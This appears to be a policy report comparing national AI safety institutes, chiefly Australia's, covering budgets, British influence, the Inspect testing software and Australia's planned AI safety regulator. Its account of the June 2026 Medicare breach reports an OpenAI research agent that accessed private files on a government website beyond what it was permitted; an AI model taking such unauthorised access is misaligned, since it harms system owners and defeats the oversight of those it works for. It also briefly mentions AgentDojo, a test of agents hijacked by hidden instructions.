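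Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, had welcomed the new body but told ABC News that its funding would make it hard to give "meaningful support and advice". He thought it would have to choose its subjects carefully. But Conroy said at the forum that she planned to work on both present and future dangers, with particular attention to harms that affect the most vulnerable people.

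The government argues that the institute can be small because other bodies do most of the work of overseeing AI. The medicines regulator already oversees AI in medical devices, financial regulators guide banks on using it, and online safety law provides enforceable codes for internet companies. A Treasury review found that consumer law protects buyers of AI products as well as it protects buyers of anything else. These regulators know their industries, but if each built its own AI laboratory, they would compete for the same few specialists. A central team that advises all of them is therefore a reasonable use of limited money.

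The argument works well for downstream harms but poorly for frontier models, because a medicines regulator has no reason to find out whether a general-purpose model can plan a cyber-attack. To find that out, the government depends on the institute, its technical partners and whatever foreign institutes choose to share. If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, A$7.5 million would employ 30 people and leave nothing for computing. Those 30 would have to cover a wider range of harms than the British institute's much larger staff. A budget near A$25 million would fit the remit better. The government could instead have kept the budget and dropped some of the tasks, but it showed no sign of doing so.

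Critics also objected to the institute's lack of authority. The reporter who broke the news of Conroy's appointment wrote in a newsletter, *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, that the institute had "no real powers". The government moved some way towards this view in November 2026, when it announced plans for a separate AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government health website (*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

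### What Australia took from Britain

For Australia, unlike most other countries, there is a record of a minister naming the British institute as a model for the design. Ayres told senators in June 2026 that the government was "carefully and deliberately" setting up its institute "much like the UK and Canadian safety institutes", inside the relevant department. This is direct evidence that the government drew on those examples, although Ayres was defending the choice at the time, and a branch of a department is also the easiest thing for any minister to create.

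Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in May 2026, which Ayres and Charlton announced in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. It is weaker evidence of British influence on the institute's design, because the government had settled the institute's host, tasks and budget five months before the announcement. The memorandum could still influence how the institute tests models.

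| Feature | Taken from Britain | Not taken from Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "AI Safety Institute", which Britain had dropped nine months before Australia adopted it | The newer British name, though The Strategist had recommended "security" |
| Tasks | Testing frontier models, safety research and work in the Network | Monitoring everyday harms, supporting regulators across government and consulting unions |
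| Staffing | In-house technical specialists, some from the UK institute | A large research staff, and leaders from frontier AI companies |
| Tools | Testing methods shared under the 2026 agreement | Technical help from CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate |
| Legal position | Part of a ministry, with voluntary access to models and no regulatory powers | Nothing important |

On Rose's scale, Australia's institute is an adoption of the British model with adjustments for local circumstances. It matches the British institute most closely in its legal position, which cost nothing to copy, and differs most where the expense was greatest. Britain gave its institute priority access to national computing programmes, while the Australian government was still assessing how much computing power the country had when it published the plan setting out its institute's mission.

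## Australia's plan for an AI safety regulator

### A breach in June, a warning in September

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), just over two weeks after the Australian institute opened, an OpenAI agent got into private files on a government website. The site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, holds figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

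The direct damage was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details, and Defence Minister Richard Marles said the data was aggregated and had since become public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

The delay angered ministers. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day, so they found the message the next afternoon, and they confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

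A reporting law would have removed only part of this delay. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice what its agent had done, and a reporting deadline can't start until a company knows it has something to report. OpenAI then waited another four weeks, which a short deadline could have prevented. The government was largely responsible for the last nine days, though OpenAI had made that delay more likely by writing to a general inbox.

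Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken too long. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its slow response, The New Indian Express reported. On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) set up a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required officials to examine what AI companies should report, how agencies share information, and whether existing offences and penalties deter such incidents. The Australian institute and other bodies worked on the review.

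PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in timing and method, though the company had cooperated constructively since. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed for an AI system that broke in while doing an ordinary research task. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

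On 10 November Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and announced a regulator. He withheld the full report at first, apparently for national security reasons, and the department published it later. Accepting every recommendation committed the government to less than it might seem. For instance, the review only asks the government to "consider" mandatory incident reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no new duty.

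### Back to legislation

The government decided to return to legislation two months before ministers heard about the breach, so the breach did not cause that decision. In December 2025 the government had paused work on ten mandatory guardrails, which gave business what it wanted, according to Johnson (2025) in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. It changed course on 15 July 2026, when Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of "Australian Standards for AI" in *AI in Australia's interests*.

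The July plan, which was mostly about other subjects, included energy rules for data centres and payment for Australian artists whose work AI companies use, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027. SBS, an Australian public broadcaster, reported that the plan was broadly welcomed but that pressure was growing for detail and for decisive action on AI's risks.

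The breach is probably why the plan then gained a regulator and duties for frontier developers. By 25 September, the day after the rapid review began, mandatory breach reporting was already a possible part of the new laws, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

### Six duties and many open questions

The November plan would impose six duties on all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, wherever they are based. The government said it would do more work and consult before giving further details, so some large questions remain open.

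| Duty | Questions still open |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment | How strict the controls must be, and who inspects them |
| Identify and manage serious risks from models | Which risks count as serious |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Whether this happens before release, and how much access testers get |
| Report incidents rapidly | The deadline, and how serious an incident must be |
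| Publish a safety and security framework | What it must contain, and whether the regulator can reject it |
| Comply with updated standards as the technology changes | Who updates them, and how much notice companies get |

The last duty addresses Charlton's earlier objection that rules for AI soon go out of date, since Parliament could let officials revise the technical standards. But companies may then be unable to work out what they have to do from the bill alone.

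The government defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. This is too vague for a law that carries penalties. The EU and South Korea go by the computing power used in training, which is a crude measure but one a company can check in advance. The law would also need to define "operate in Australia". OpenAI clearly operates there, but a Chinese developer that posts an open-weight model online may have no Australian office or customers, even if thousands of Australians download the model.

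Breaching the duties would bring "significant penalties", but ministers have not said how large they would be or estimated the cost of compliance. They still intend to legislate in 2027 but have not set a date for the bill. A parliamentary committee on AI was due to report by 30 November 2026, so its findings could influence the drafting.

### A possible new crime

The government is considering changes to the criminal law separately from the six duties. The review suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". It also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

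The case for a new offence is that existing ones may not cover cases like the Medicare breach. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to break in. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said that companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Several Australian AI experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically committed a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

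The idea has a precedent in Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, which is unrelated to the UK institute and makes a company liable for failing to prevent bribery by people acting on its behalf. *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害* (2026), from the Taiwanese site Yam News, points out that the Australian version would go further, because it would start from the harm a model does rather than require an existing crime such as bribery.

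### What the institute would do

Officials said the Australian institute would carry out the independent safety assessments of AI models. The regulator would work with it and enforce the duties. In practice, the institute would become the regulator's technical arm, a much firmer role than its present one of testing models by agreement and advising other regulators.

The government has not said where the regulator will sit, or whether it will eventually absorb the institute. The plan for the two to work together suggests they will be separate bodies, at least at first. It is also unclear whether the institute would test every frontier model or only those the regulator chose, and whether private testing firms could do some of the work. The government has not announced more money for the institute, whose budget averages about A$7.5 million a year.

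Developers can launch several models in a single day, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in September. To examine each new model thoroughly and keep up its work on everyday harms, the institute would need many more testers and much more computing power than that budget would pay for. It could instead check the developers' own safety reports and fully test only the most worrying cases, which would cost less but give weaker assurance.

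The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised a related objection. It wants the government to set clear skill requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society has an interest in professional standards for its members, but the question is good, and the government had not publicly answered it by early December.

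The new role might also make developers trust the institute less, especially if it had to pass everything it learned to the regulator. The bill could limit this by letting the institute keep some research findings confidential while requiring it to report serious dangers.

### How the plan departs from Britain

The November plan differs from the British model in its legal position, the feature that Australia's institute had copied most closely. Albanese promised to make evaluations compulsory, but about three weeks later Burnham was still only offering them to companies.

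The Australian plan would provide mandatory incident reporting, one of the three powers that British MPs found missing in the UK. It would probably also provide the second, a way to obtain models, depending on how much access an "independent evaluation" involves. The plan does not so far include the third, a power to halt a release, although a regulator could fine a company for releasing a dangerous model.

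Australia would also keep testing separate from enforcement, whereas the EU's AI Office does both. Australia risks fairly little by trying this because its institute is new and has few established relationships with developers. If Britain did the same, it would risk three years of cooperation with them.

### Is Australia a "first mover"?

When Australia announced its plan for mandatory safeguards on frontier models, the EU's duties on risk, security and incident reporting were already in force, and the European Commission had been enforcing them since August. South Korea also had a law, while Australia had no bill. Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), but that is wrong for mandatory safeguards on frontier models.

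The claim is stronger for the criminal offence. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that no other country has legislated liability on those terms. But the government is only considering the offence, so another country could still legislate first.

Australia might also go further than the EU in regulating unreleased models, since the EU's AI Act may exempt accidents during a developer's own testing. The Australian duties are meant to cover security during both development and deployment. If the bill clearly applies to internal models, it would close the gap that caused Australia's own problem. The agent that prompted the bill would fall outside its evaluation rules if it covers only products on sale.

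### Objections and replies

The plan's most obvious fault is its lack of detail. The duties could be strict or almost meaningless, depending on details the government has yet to provide. Ministers can reasonably reply that they have to consult before they draft, and that a rushed law might be a poor fit for the next generation of models. But the Albanese government has already prepared mandatory rules once and then shelved them, so an announcement alone is weak evidence that a law will follow.

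Worries about state power apply most to the criminal offence. The review acknowledges that even developers do not know the full extent of the risks from their models, so a company could be prosecuted over behaviour that nobody foresaw. The "reasonable steps" test should protect a careful developer, but this depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Yam News interprets the proposal as requiring the company to prove it had taken adequate precautions. The government has not published a draft, and it could ease this concern by leaving the burden with the prosecution.

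Another risk is that the government will be too friendly to AI companies. The review recommends staff exchanges with frontier AI companies and continued government efforts to attract their research and safety work to Australia. OpenAI is already involved in building a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney. Exchanges would give officials technical knowledge that the institute badly needs. But a government seeking investment from a company may hesitate to punish it, which is a good reason to give the regulator some independence from ministers.

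The plan's most serious weakness may be Australia's limited leverage over foreign developers. Australia is a much smaller market than the EU, and a company that disliked the rules could delay its newest model there or withhold it. The review proposes drawing developers into the country, since a company with staff and buildings in Australia has more to lose. The government could also keep its rules close to the EU's, so that developers could reuse much of the paperwork they already prepare.

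None of this would help much if the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Australian testers, as it did with British testers in September. Incident reports should be easier to obtain than unreleased models, because they reveal less about the technology and because Trump's AI task force has called for developers to report security incidents.

Pearlman (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, that experts had been calling for stronger rules since the breach became public. Developers' public responses to the regulator itself are hard to find. OpenAI apologised before the announcement, and only for the breach. The companies may be waiting for the consultation, when they can argue over definitions and deadlines that the government has not yet written.

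## Visits, advisers, agreements and shared software

Ayres told senators that Australia was setting up its institute "much like" the British and Canadian ones, but he did not explain how his officials had learned about the British design. They could have read about it on the UK institute's website, heard about it from a visiting minister, or hired someone who had worked in London. Agreements and shared software are much easier to document than conversations, which mostly leave little public record.

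### Narayan's visit to Canberra

Kanishka Narayan, then Britain's minister for AI and online safety, signed a memorandum of understanding with Charlton in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources called the agreement a framework for technical cooperation. Australia had announced its institute exactly six months earlier, so the visit could not have prompted its creation. But the institute would not open for another eight days, and the agreement could still affect how its staff worked.

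The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims, the first of which is to share information and expertise on new AI capabilities and risks, and on good ways to test AI systems. This is probably the most valuable part for Australia, because the UK institute had far more testing experience, but it does not include access to unreleased models.

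The second aim is joint research, including on how to measure, test and manage risks. The overview lists no projects or funding. The CSIRO-led study of how people can oversee AI systems, which Charlton described in July, has British partners and may be an early result. The third aim, supporting the Network, adds little because both countries were founding members and their researchers had already run hacking tests together.

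The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes the agreement a little more ambitiously, saying it would "open the door to staff exchanges" between the institutes. This wording does not commit anyone to sending staff, and neither the Australian overview nor the statement that Ayres and Charlton issued that day mentions exchanges.

Australia had signed a similar memorandum with Canada eleven weeks earlier and published the full text. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) covers exchanges of talent, joint studies of AI-generated content, and research on testing tools and safeguards. The two departments had 30 days to name the officials responsible and 180 days to write a work plan. The agreement provides no funding, creates no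 legal obligations and does not authorise either country to share classified information.

The British memorandum may well have similar terms, since governments tend to reuse the wording of such agreements. Australia signed with Canada first, which is a small reason not to treat Britain as its only model.

### Earlier trips

Australia had a more promising chance to pick up the British model in November 2023, when Ed Husic, then its industry minister, attended the Bletchley summit in the same week that the UK institute opened. But he went on to prepare binding rules for high-risk AI, and Australia announced an institute only after he had left the job, so knowing about the model was not enough to make a government adopt it.

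Three months after Bletchley, Michelle Donelan, whose department contained the UK institute, and Michelle Rowland, Australia's communications minister, signed an agreement in London on online safety and security. The UK government's *UK-Australia cooperation in online safety and security* (2024) sets out the agreement, which covers child safety, scams, disinformation and other online harms, and includes AI only as a technology that affects them. The agreement also created a yearly policy dialogue, where officials might have discussed the UK institute, but a different department from Rowland's later set up Australia's institute.

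Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was among the outside experts who also visited Australia while it was deciding what to do about AI. She went to Canberra and Sydney, according to *Byte-Sized Diplomacy* (2024), an article from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank. Her Sydney talk on 22 August 2024 was about people's rights and the public's part in governing AI, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Dr Alondra Nelson* (2024), which does not mention safety institutes.

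Nelson drew on two American documents, the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Biden's executive order. She argued that governments should regulate outcomes, such as access to healthcare, and that existing laws often already apply. Any model she brought to Australia was American and had more to do with law than with testing.

The Lowy Institute article suggested that Australia might benefit from its own institute. It also quoted Connor Leahy, head of the London AI safety company Conjecture, who thought Australia should take advantage of the growing network of institutes. Leahy gave this advice in an interview and did not speak for the British government.

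Charlton had several chances to meet British officials after Australia announced its institute. New Kerala's *Australia's AI Minister Visits India for Tech Summit, Bilateral Talks* reported that he hoped to strengthen technology ties with Britain and others at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He also planned to meet British, Canadian and EU partners at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to the Australian Government's *Visit to USA to advance Australia's AI agenda*.

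Some of the best-documented conversations about the Australian institute before it opened were with the AI company Anthropic. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released emails and a briefing under freedom of information law that record the government's dealings with the company. Charlton met Anthropic in the United States in August 2025, three months before he announced the institute. Ayres's office later sent Anthropic an advance copy of the National AI Plan. In February 2026 a government adviser told the company that officials would arrange meetings about "the role of the Safety Institute and its engagement model".

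The government also agreed a memorandum with Anthropic, which officials thought might lead to a more detailed arrangement on AI safety. These papers concern one company, so they don't show how often Australian officials spoke to officials in London. But an institute that depends on voluntary access has good reason to discuss its working methods with developers, and those talks may influence it as much as advice from another institute does.

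### Advisers and former staff

Henry de Zoete, now a director of the UK institute, led the work on setting it up and on the Bletchley summit when he was Sunak's adviser on AI. He was then Britain's joint lead negotiator for the Seoul summit.

Henry de Zoete left Downing Street in July 2024 and became a senior adviser to the Oxford Martin School's AI governance group at the University of Oxford, according to the school's *Henry de Zoete*. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported that he returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he had become the institute's director.

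The UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists no post with a foreign institute. De Zoete's clearest opportunity to spread the British model was as a diplomat in Seoul, but even there Britain did not get anyone to promise to copy its institute.

There is no public record of a British official formally advising Australia on the design of its institute, or working there on loan from another employer. Informal advice is plausible, since the two governments are close and their researchers had worked together in the Network.

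By July 2026, former UK institute staff had joined the Australian institute, which is firmer evidence of British influence. They bring knowledge that is hard to get from published papers, such as how long a test takes to set up or what to do when a developer allows only a few days for testing. They are more likely to influence the institute's methods than its structure, which the government had decided before the institute opened.

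Experts also moved between Britain and North America. Paul Christiano sat on the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and became head of AI safety at the US institute in April 2024. He was already a well-known American researcher and would probably have brought many of the same ideas to the job without serving on the British board. Yoshua Bengio also sat on the board and has advised the Canadian government on AI. Britain had built its own institute partly on foreign advice, so it is hard to say which ideas were originally British.

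British officials gained more influence over the Network in July 2025, when its members met in Vancouver and elected Oliver Ilott, then director of the UK institute, as chair, according to *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (Goo, 2025). The post had been vacant since Elizabeth Kelly left the US institute. A chair can steer members' joint work, but most members already had an institute or something similar by then.

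### Agreements with Canada, France and Singapore

Britain's partnership with Canada, announced in May 2024, is the agreement most likely to have affected an institute's design, because it came before the Canadian institute opened. The two governments planned to share expertise in testing, look for joint research projects and enable staff secondments between the two countries.

The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes three areas of work. They will develop compatible standards for AI security and share more information, including lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient. They will also hold regular discussions about frontier models and testing methods, and will "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

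After 29 months, the governments were still only exploring staff exchanges, although they had planned secondments in 2024. This suggests that few people had moved. Exchanges are hard to arrange because a small institute that lends an experienced tester may have nobody to replace them, and the host has to give a foreign official access to confidential work.

The renewal's information-sharing terms may be more useful. Britain and Canada will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Governments are likely to classify a warning that a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. An ordinary memorandum may not allow them to share such a warning, and Australia's agreement with Canada does not.

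Australia could receive such warnings through the Five Eyes, especially as its signals intelligence agency is a technical partner of its institute. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and France are not members and would need another arrangement. For the most urgent information, belonging to the Five Eyes may therefore matter more than having an institute modelled on Britain's.

In February 2024 the UK institute also formed a partnership on AI safety with Inria, one of the four bodies that France grouped into INESIA almost a year later. British methods may have reached INESIA through this partnership, but it involved only one member and is not evidence that British officials suggested the grouping.

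Singapore's agreement with Britain came too late to explain why Singapore has an AI safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre took on that role in May 2024, and the two governments signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI safety that November. The agreement could still help the two institutes work together.

Countries can also cooperate with Britain without founding an institute. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada as "middle powers" with which Britain would work on AI security, Reuters reported. Germany has no institute like Britain's, so Britain does not appear to require its partners to have one.

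### How Inspect works and who uses it

Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, is the easiest part of the British model to copy exactly. The institute released it free of charge in May 2024, under a licence that lets anyone use and change the code. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts.

| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Holds the questions and the correct answers | A train has 8 carriages with 64 seats each, and 37 seats are broken. How many seats can passengers use? The correct answer is 475. |
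| Solver | Sets out how the model should tackle each question | Ask the model to reason step by step and end with a number |
| Scorer | Grades the model's answer | Find the last number in the answer and compare it with 475 |

The three parts make up a "task", which testers can run on another model by changing one setting. Inspect logs the prompts, answers and scores, so other people can check why a model failed. For tests of agents, the solver can also give the model tools, such as a command line on an isolated practice computer, and let it work until it finishes or reaches a limit.

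Small choices in a task can change the result. In the example, if a model ended its reply with "475 of the 512 seats", the scorer would pick out 512 and mark a correct answer wrong. The Network's first trial had a similar problem.

Institutes that share a task also share its scorer, which makes their results easier to compare. But they could also share a mistake that nobody notices, a risk Thurnherr raised, so testers should still read a sample of the answers themselves.

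Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several national institutes already use Inspect, without naming them. The US institute is one of them. In January 2025 it published a version of AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, that it had adapted to run in Inspect. The Australian and EU researchers who joined Britain's hacking tests in 2025 probably used Inspect too, because both benchmarks in those tests have Inspect versions.

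Canada has both benefited from the software and contributed to it. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, worked with the UK institute and the non-profit Arcadia Impact on a public library of tests for Inspect. Singapore and Japan have their own testing tools but may also use Inspect.

The first institutes abroad, in the United States and Japan, opened before Britain released Inspect, so the software cannot explain their creation. Singapore's institute opened less than two weeks after the release and already had a local toolkit. Inspect could have saved later institutes the time and money needed to build the same basic software. A new institute still needs specialists who can write good questions and interpret the results, and enough computing power to run the tests.

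Free software is harder to take away than early access to a model. If Britain stopped maintaining Inspect, other institutes could keep their copies and develop them further. This makes Inspect the most dependable form of British help, especially for a small institute.

Britain also has a commercial reason to share Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard software for public bodies, developers and private testing firms, if the government keeps supporting it. British firms would benefit because they could work with the team that develops the software and hire people who already know it. But companies and non-profits anywhere can use Inspect, so its success is weak evidence that governments are copying the institute itself.

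### "Often with UK assistance"

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up organisations like the UK institute, "often with UK assistance". They cite the British government's announcement of the Seoul agreement for the number, but the agreement's backers include Germany and Italy, which do not appear to have comparable institutes. They do not describe the assistance, so that claim has to be checked country by country.

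| Country | British contact before the institute opened or was announced | Explanation that does not need British help |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Talks before the Bletchley summit | NIST's existing AI work and Biden's executive order |
| Japan | Bletchley summit | The G7's Hiroshima process and an existing agency |
| Singapore | Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted | A university centre that already had funding |
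| South Korea | Joint hosting of the Seoul summit | A host government's wish for something to announce |
| Canada | AI safety partnership of May 2024 | CIFAR's existing research programme |
| France | UK institute's partnership with Inria | Existing laboratories and the approaching Paris summit |
| India | Bletchley and Seoul summits | The IndiaAI Mission |
| Australia | Joint tests through the Network | A domestic campaign and the abandoned AI Act |

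Of the eight countries, Canada, France and Australia had working contacts with Britain that went beyond summits and could have helped them prepare an institute, but these contacts do not prove that Britain helped with the design. The United States was more of a partner than a recipient, and the evidence for the other four consists mainly of diplomacy. It is therefore safer to say that Britain helped "sometimes, and mostly indirectly" than that it helped "often".

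The claim is stronger if organising summits counts as assistance. Britain organised the first summit and co-hosted the second, and several governments announced their institutes around the time of such meetings. Pressure from the summits is therefore an alternative explanation to British advice, but Britain helped create that pressure.

Agreements probably did more than visits, advisers or shared software to help governments that were still preparing an institute, and Canada is the best example. Software and former staff have done more than agreements to spread British testing methods. Ministerial visits mostly publicised cooperation that was already under way or agreed, and there is little evidence that individual advisers designed institutes abroad.

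Domestic campaigns explain Australia's decision better than visits, advisers, agreements or shared software do. Information Age reported that the announcement followed years of advocacy, including calls from the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering. Britain still had some influence on the campaign, because campaigners kept pointing to foreign institutes, which they could do without British help. When the UTS Human Technology Institute welcomed the government's decision, it named the institutes of Britain, the United States and Japan.

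Competition is the least supported explanation for why countries founded institutes. Neither the Australian campaigners nor Charlton named a rival country whose institute was taking business from Australia. Japan set out to match Britain's staffing, but only when its own institute was almost two years old.

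## How the institutes' powers, tasks and budgets differ

Agreements and shared software spread British testing methods, but the institutes remain very unlike one another.

| Body | Host body | Legal power over developers | Access to unreleased models | Main risks covered | Staff | Budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | None | By agreement with the major developers | Cyber-attacks, weapons, loss of control, crime | About 200, just over half of them technical | £60 million, before the 2026 Budget increase |
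| US | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | By agreement | Cyber-attacks, weapons, foreign AI | 34 evaluators, by a Korean newspaper's count | US$10 million |
| Japan | IPA, a government agency | None | No legal right | Harmful output, fairness, privacy, security; weapons tests planned | 31, with 60 planned for 2026–27 | ¥8.8 billion, one-off |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | None | No legal right | Failures across languages and cultures, unsafe agents, AI-made content | Unclear | S$10 million, for the whole centre |
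| South Korea | ETRI, a state-funded institute | None; the science ministry enforces the law | No legal right | Risks from advanced AI | 6 technical evaluators | 10–20 billion won, tentative |
| Canada | Industry ministry | None | No legal right | AI safety research, cybersecurity | Mostly outside researchers | C$10 million |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information, test, restrict and fine | Can demand access, though its reach before release is disputed | Weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, manipulation, fundamental rights | 71 in the two most relevant units | Unclear |
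| France | Defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None | No legal right | National security, reliability, support for regulation | Employees of four member bodies | Unclear |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | None | No legal right | Bias, voice cloning, local needs | Small central team | ₹200 million available at the start |
| Australia | Industry department | None, though a regulator is planned | No legal right; agreements with unnamed developers | Frontier risks and everyday harms | Unclear | A$7.5 million on average |

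In 2024 CFG, a Brussels think tank, divided the institutes into those set up as new bodies, such as the British, American and Japanese ones, and those that grew out of existing bodies, such as the AI Office. It thought the second approach could be more comprehensive but also more bureaucratic. The division looks less useful now, because the American and Japanese institutes both depend heavily on older agencies.

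Britain abolished DSIT, the department that hosted its institute, in July 2026. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that any reorganisation takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models". Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that he asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. The institute was still publishing major work that autumn, so the move doesn't appear to have stopped it.

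### What the institutes have to do

The British and American institutes work mainly on security threats. India's and Singapore's have done more on problems that ordinary users encounter, such as biased answers or safeguards that work only in English. The EU, Japan, France and Australia each expect one body to do some of both kinds of work.

The boundary between security threats and everyday harms is less clear than the institutes' names suggest, and the two governments put some of the same crimes in different categories. Britain counts fraud as a security risk, as Kyle (2025) told the Commons science committee in a letter, whereas Australia's plan treats a voice-cloning scam as a downstream harm. Weatherall groups such scams with "nudify" apps and with chatbots that have isolated teenagers.

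In late 2024 Tech Policy Press described concerns that a narrow focus on safety would sideline other harms. Whether that happens depends on how the rest of a government handles those harms. Kyle told UK Parliament in February 2025 that his department dealt with bias "in other places", including a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That was a fair answer then, but it is weaker now that the department no longer exists and several ministries have divided up its work.

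Only the EU's AI Office enforces rules itself. In South Korea, a ministry enforces the rules and an institute can advise it, and Australia plans a similar arrangement with its new regulator. Companies will often act on advice alone when a flaw is embarrassing and easy to fix. OpenAI fixed the flaws that American testers found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, although the testers had no power over it. A comparison on the website veda.ng separates measuring, standardising and enforcing, but its claim that only enforcement "changes a lab's week" is too strong.

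Advice is much less effective when a company does not want to act. In a Commons debate in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that the UK institute's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. In the same debate, the government said that other laws cover AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allowed it to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content.

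Dodds's example is weak evidence about the quality of British testing, because the institute could not have stopped the release whatever it found. The government's answer is reasonable for abusive images, which a regulator can pursue after release, though the victims will already have suffered. It is a poor answer for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a single misuse might be a disaster.

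The mandates also differ in which AI systems they cover. Britain, the United States and the AI Office's safety unit concentrate on frontier models. India and Japan pay more attention to AI in particular languages, industries and public services, and Singapore has specialised in methods for testing across languages. Canada mostly funds research that could apply to any advanced system. Australia's institute has to test frontier models and help regulators with products already in use.

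Budgets only partly explain these choices. The American institute has a budget similar to Singapore's, but it has tested unreleased frontier models because the companies that make them are American and agreed to the tests. Singapore's institute would still need to persuade those companies even if its budget were ten times larger.

### Checking Weatherall's comparison

Published comparisons of the institutes' budgets go out of date quickly. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed British funding as £100 million until 2030, a sum the institute would now spend in less than two years. Most of the figures in Weatherall's July 2026 comparison agree with official ones.

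Weatherall puts the Australian institute's budget at A$29.4 million over four years, which is slightly too low. Weatherall's figure for the British institute is about A$460 million from the 2025 spending review, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported as £240 million. DSIT (2025) planned to spend this money evenly over four years, which meant a 9% cash cut from the 2025–26 level, even though the institute was to maintain its current operations.

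Singapore's A$11 million a year matches the S$10 million for the whole Digital Trust Centre, at A$1.10 to the Singapore dollar. For Canada, Weatherall gives about A$50 million over five years. The official figure is C$50 million, which is about A$55 million at the 2025 exchange rate of about A$1.10 to the Canadian dollar.

These differences are small. The periods are more likely to mislead a reader, because the comparison puts totals for four or five years next to an annual one and gives no period for the British figure. Canada and Singapore have about the same annual budget, but the printed figure for Canada is more than four times Singapore's.

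### The budgets per year and per person

Australia's budget averages A$7.5 million a year (29.848 ÷ 4) and Canada's C$10 million (50 ÷ 5). The British and Singaporean budgets are converted at Weatherall's rates. The conversion for the American budget also uses Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which valued £120 million at US$161 million in October 2026, or US$1.34 to the pound. At A$1.92 to the pound, a US dollar is worth about A$1.43. The range for Canada covers exchange rates from A$1.00 to A$1.10 per Canadian dollar, and the populations are rounded.

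| Country | Annual budget | In Australian dollars | Population | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £60 million | A$115 million | 69 million | A$1.67 |
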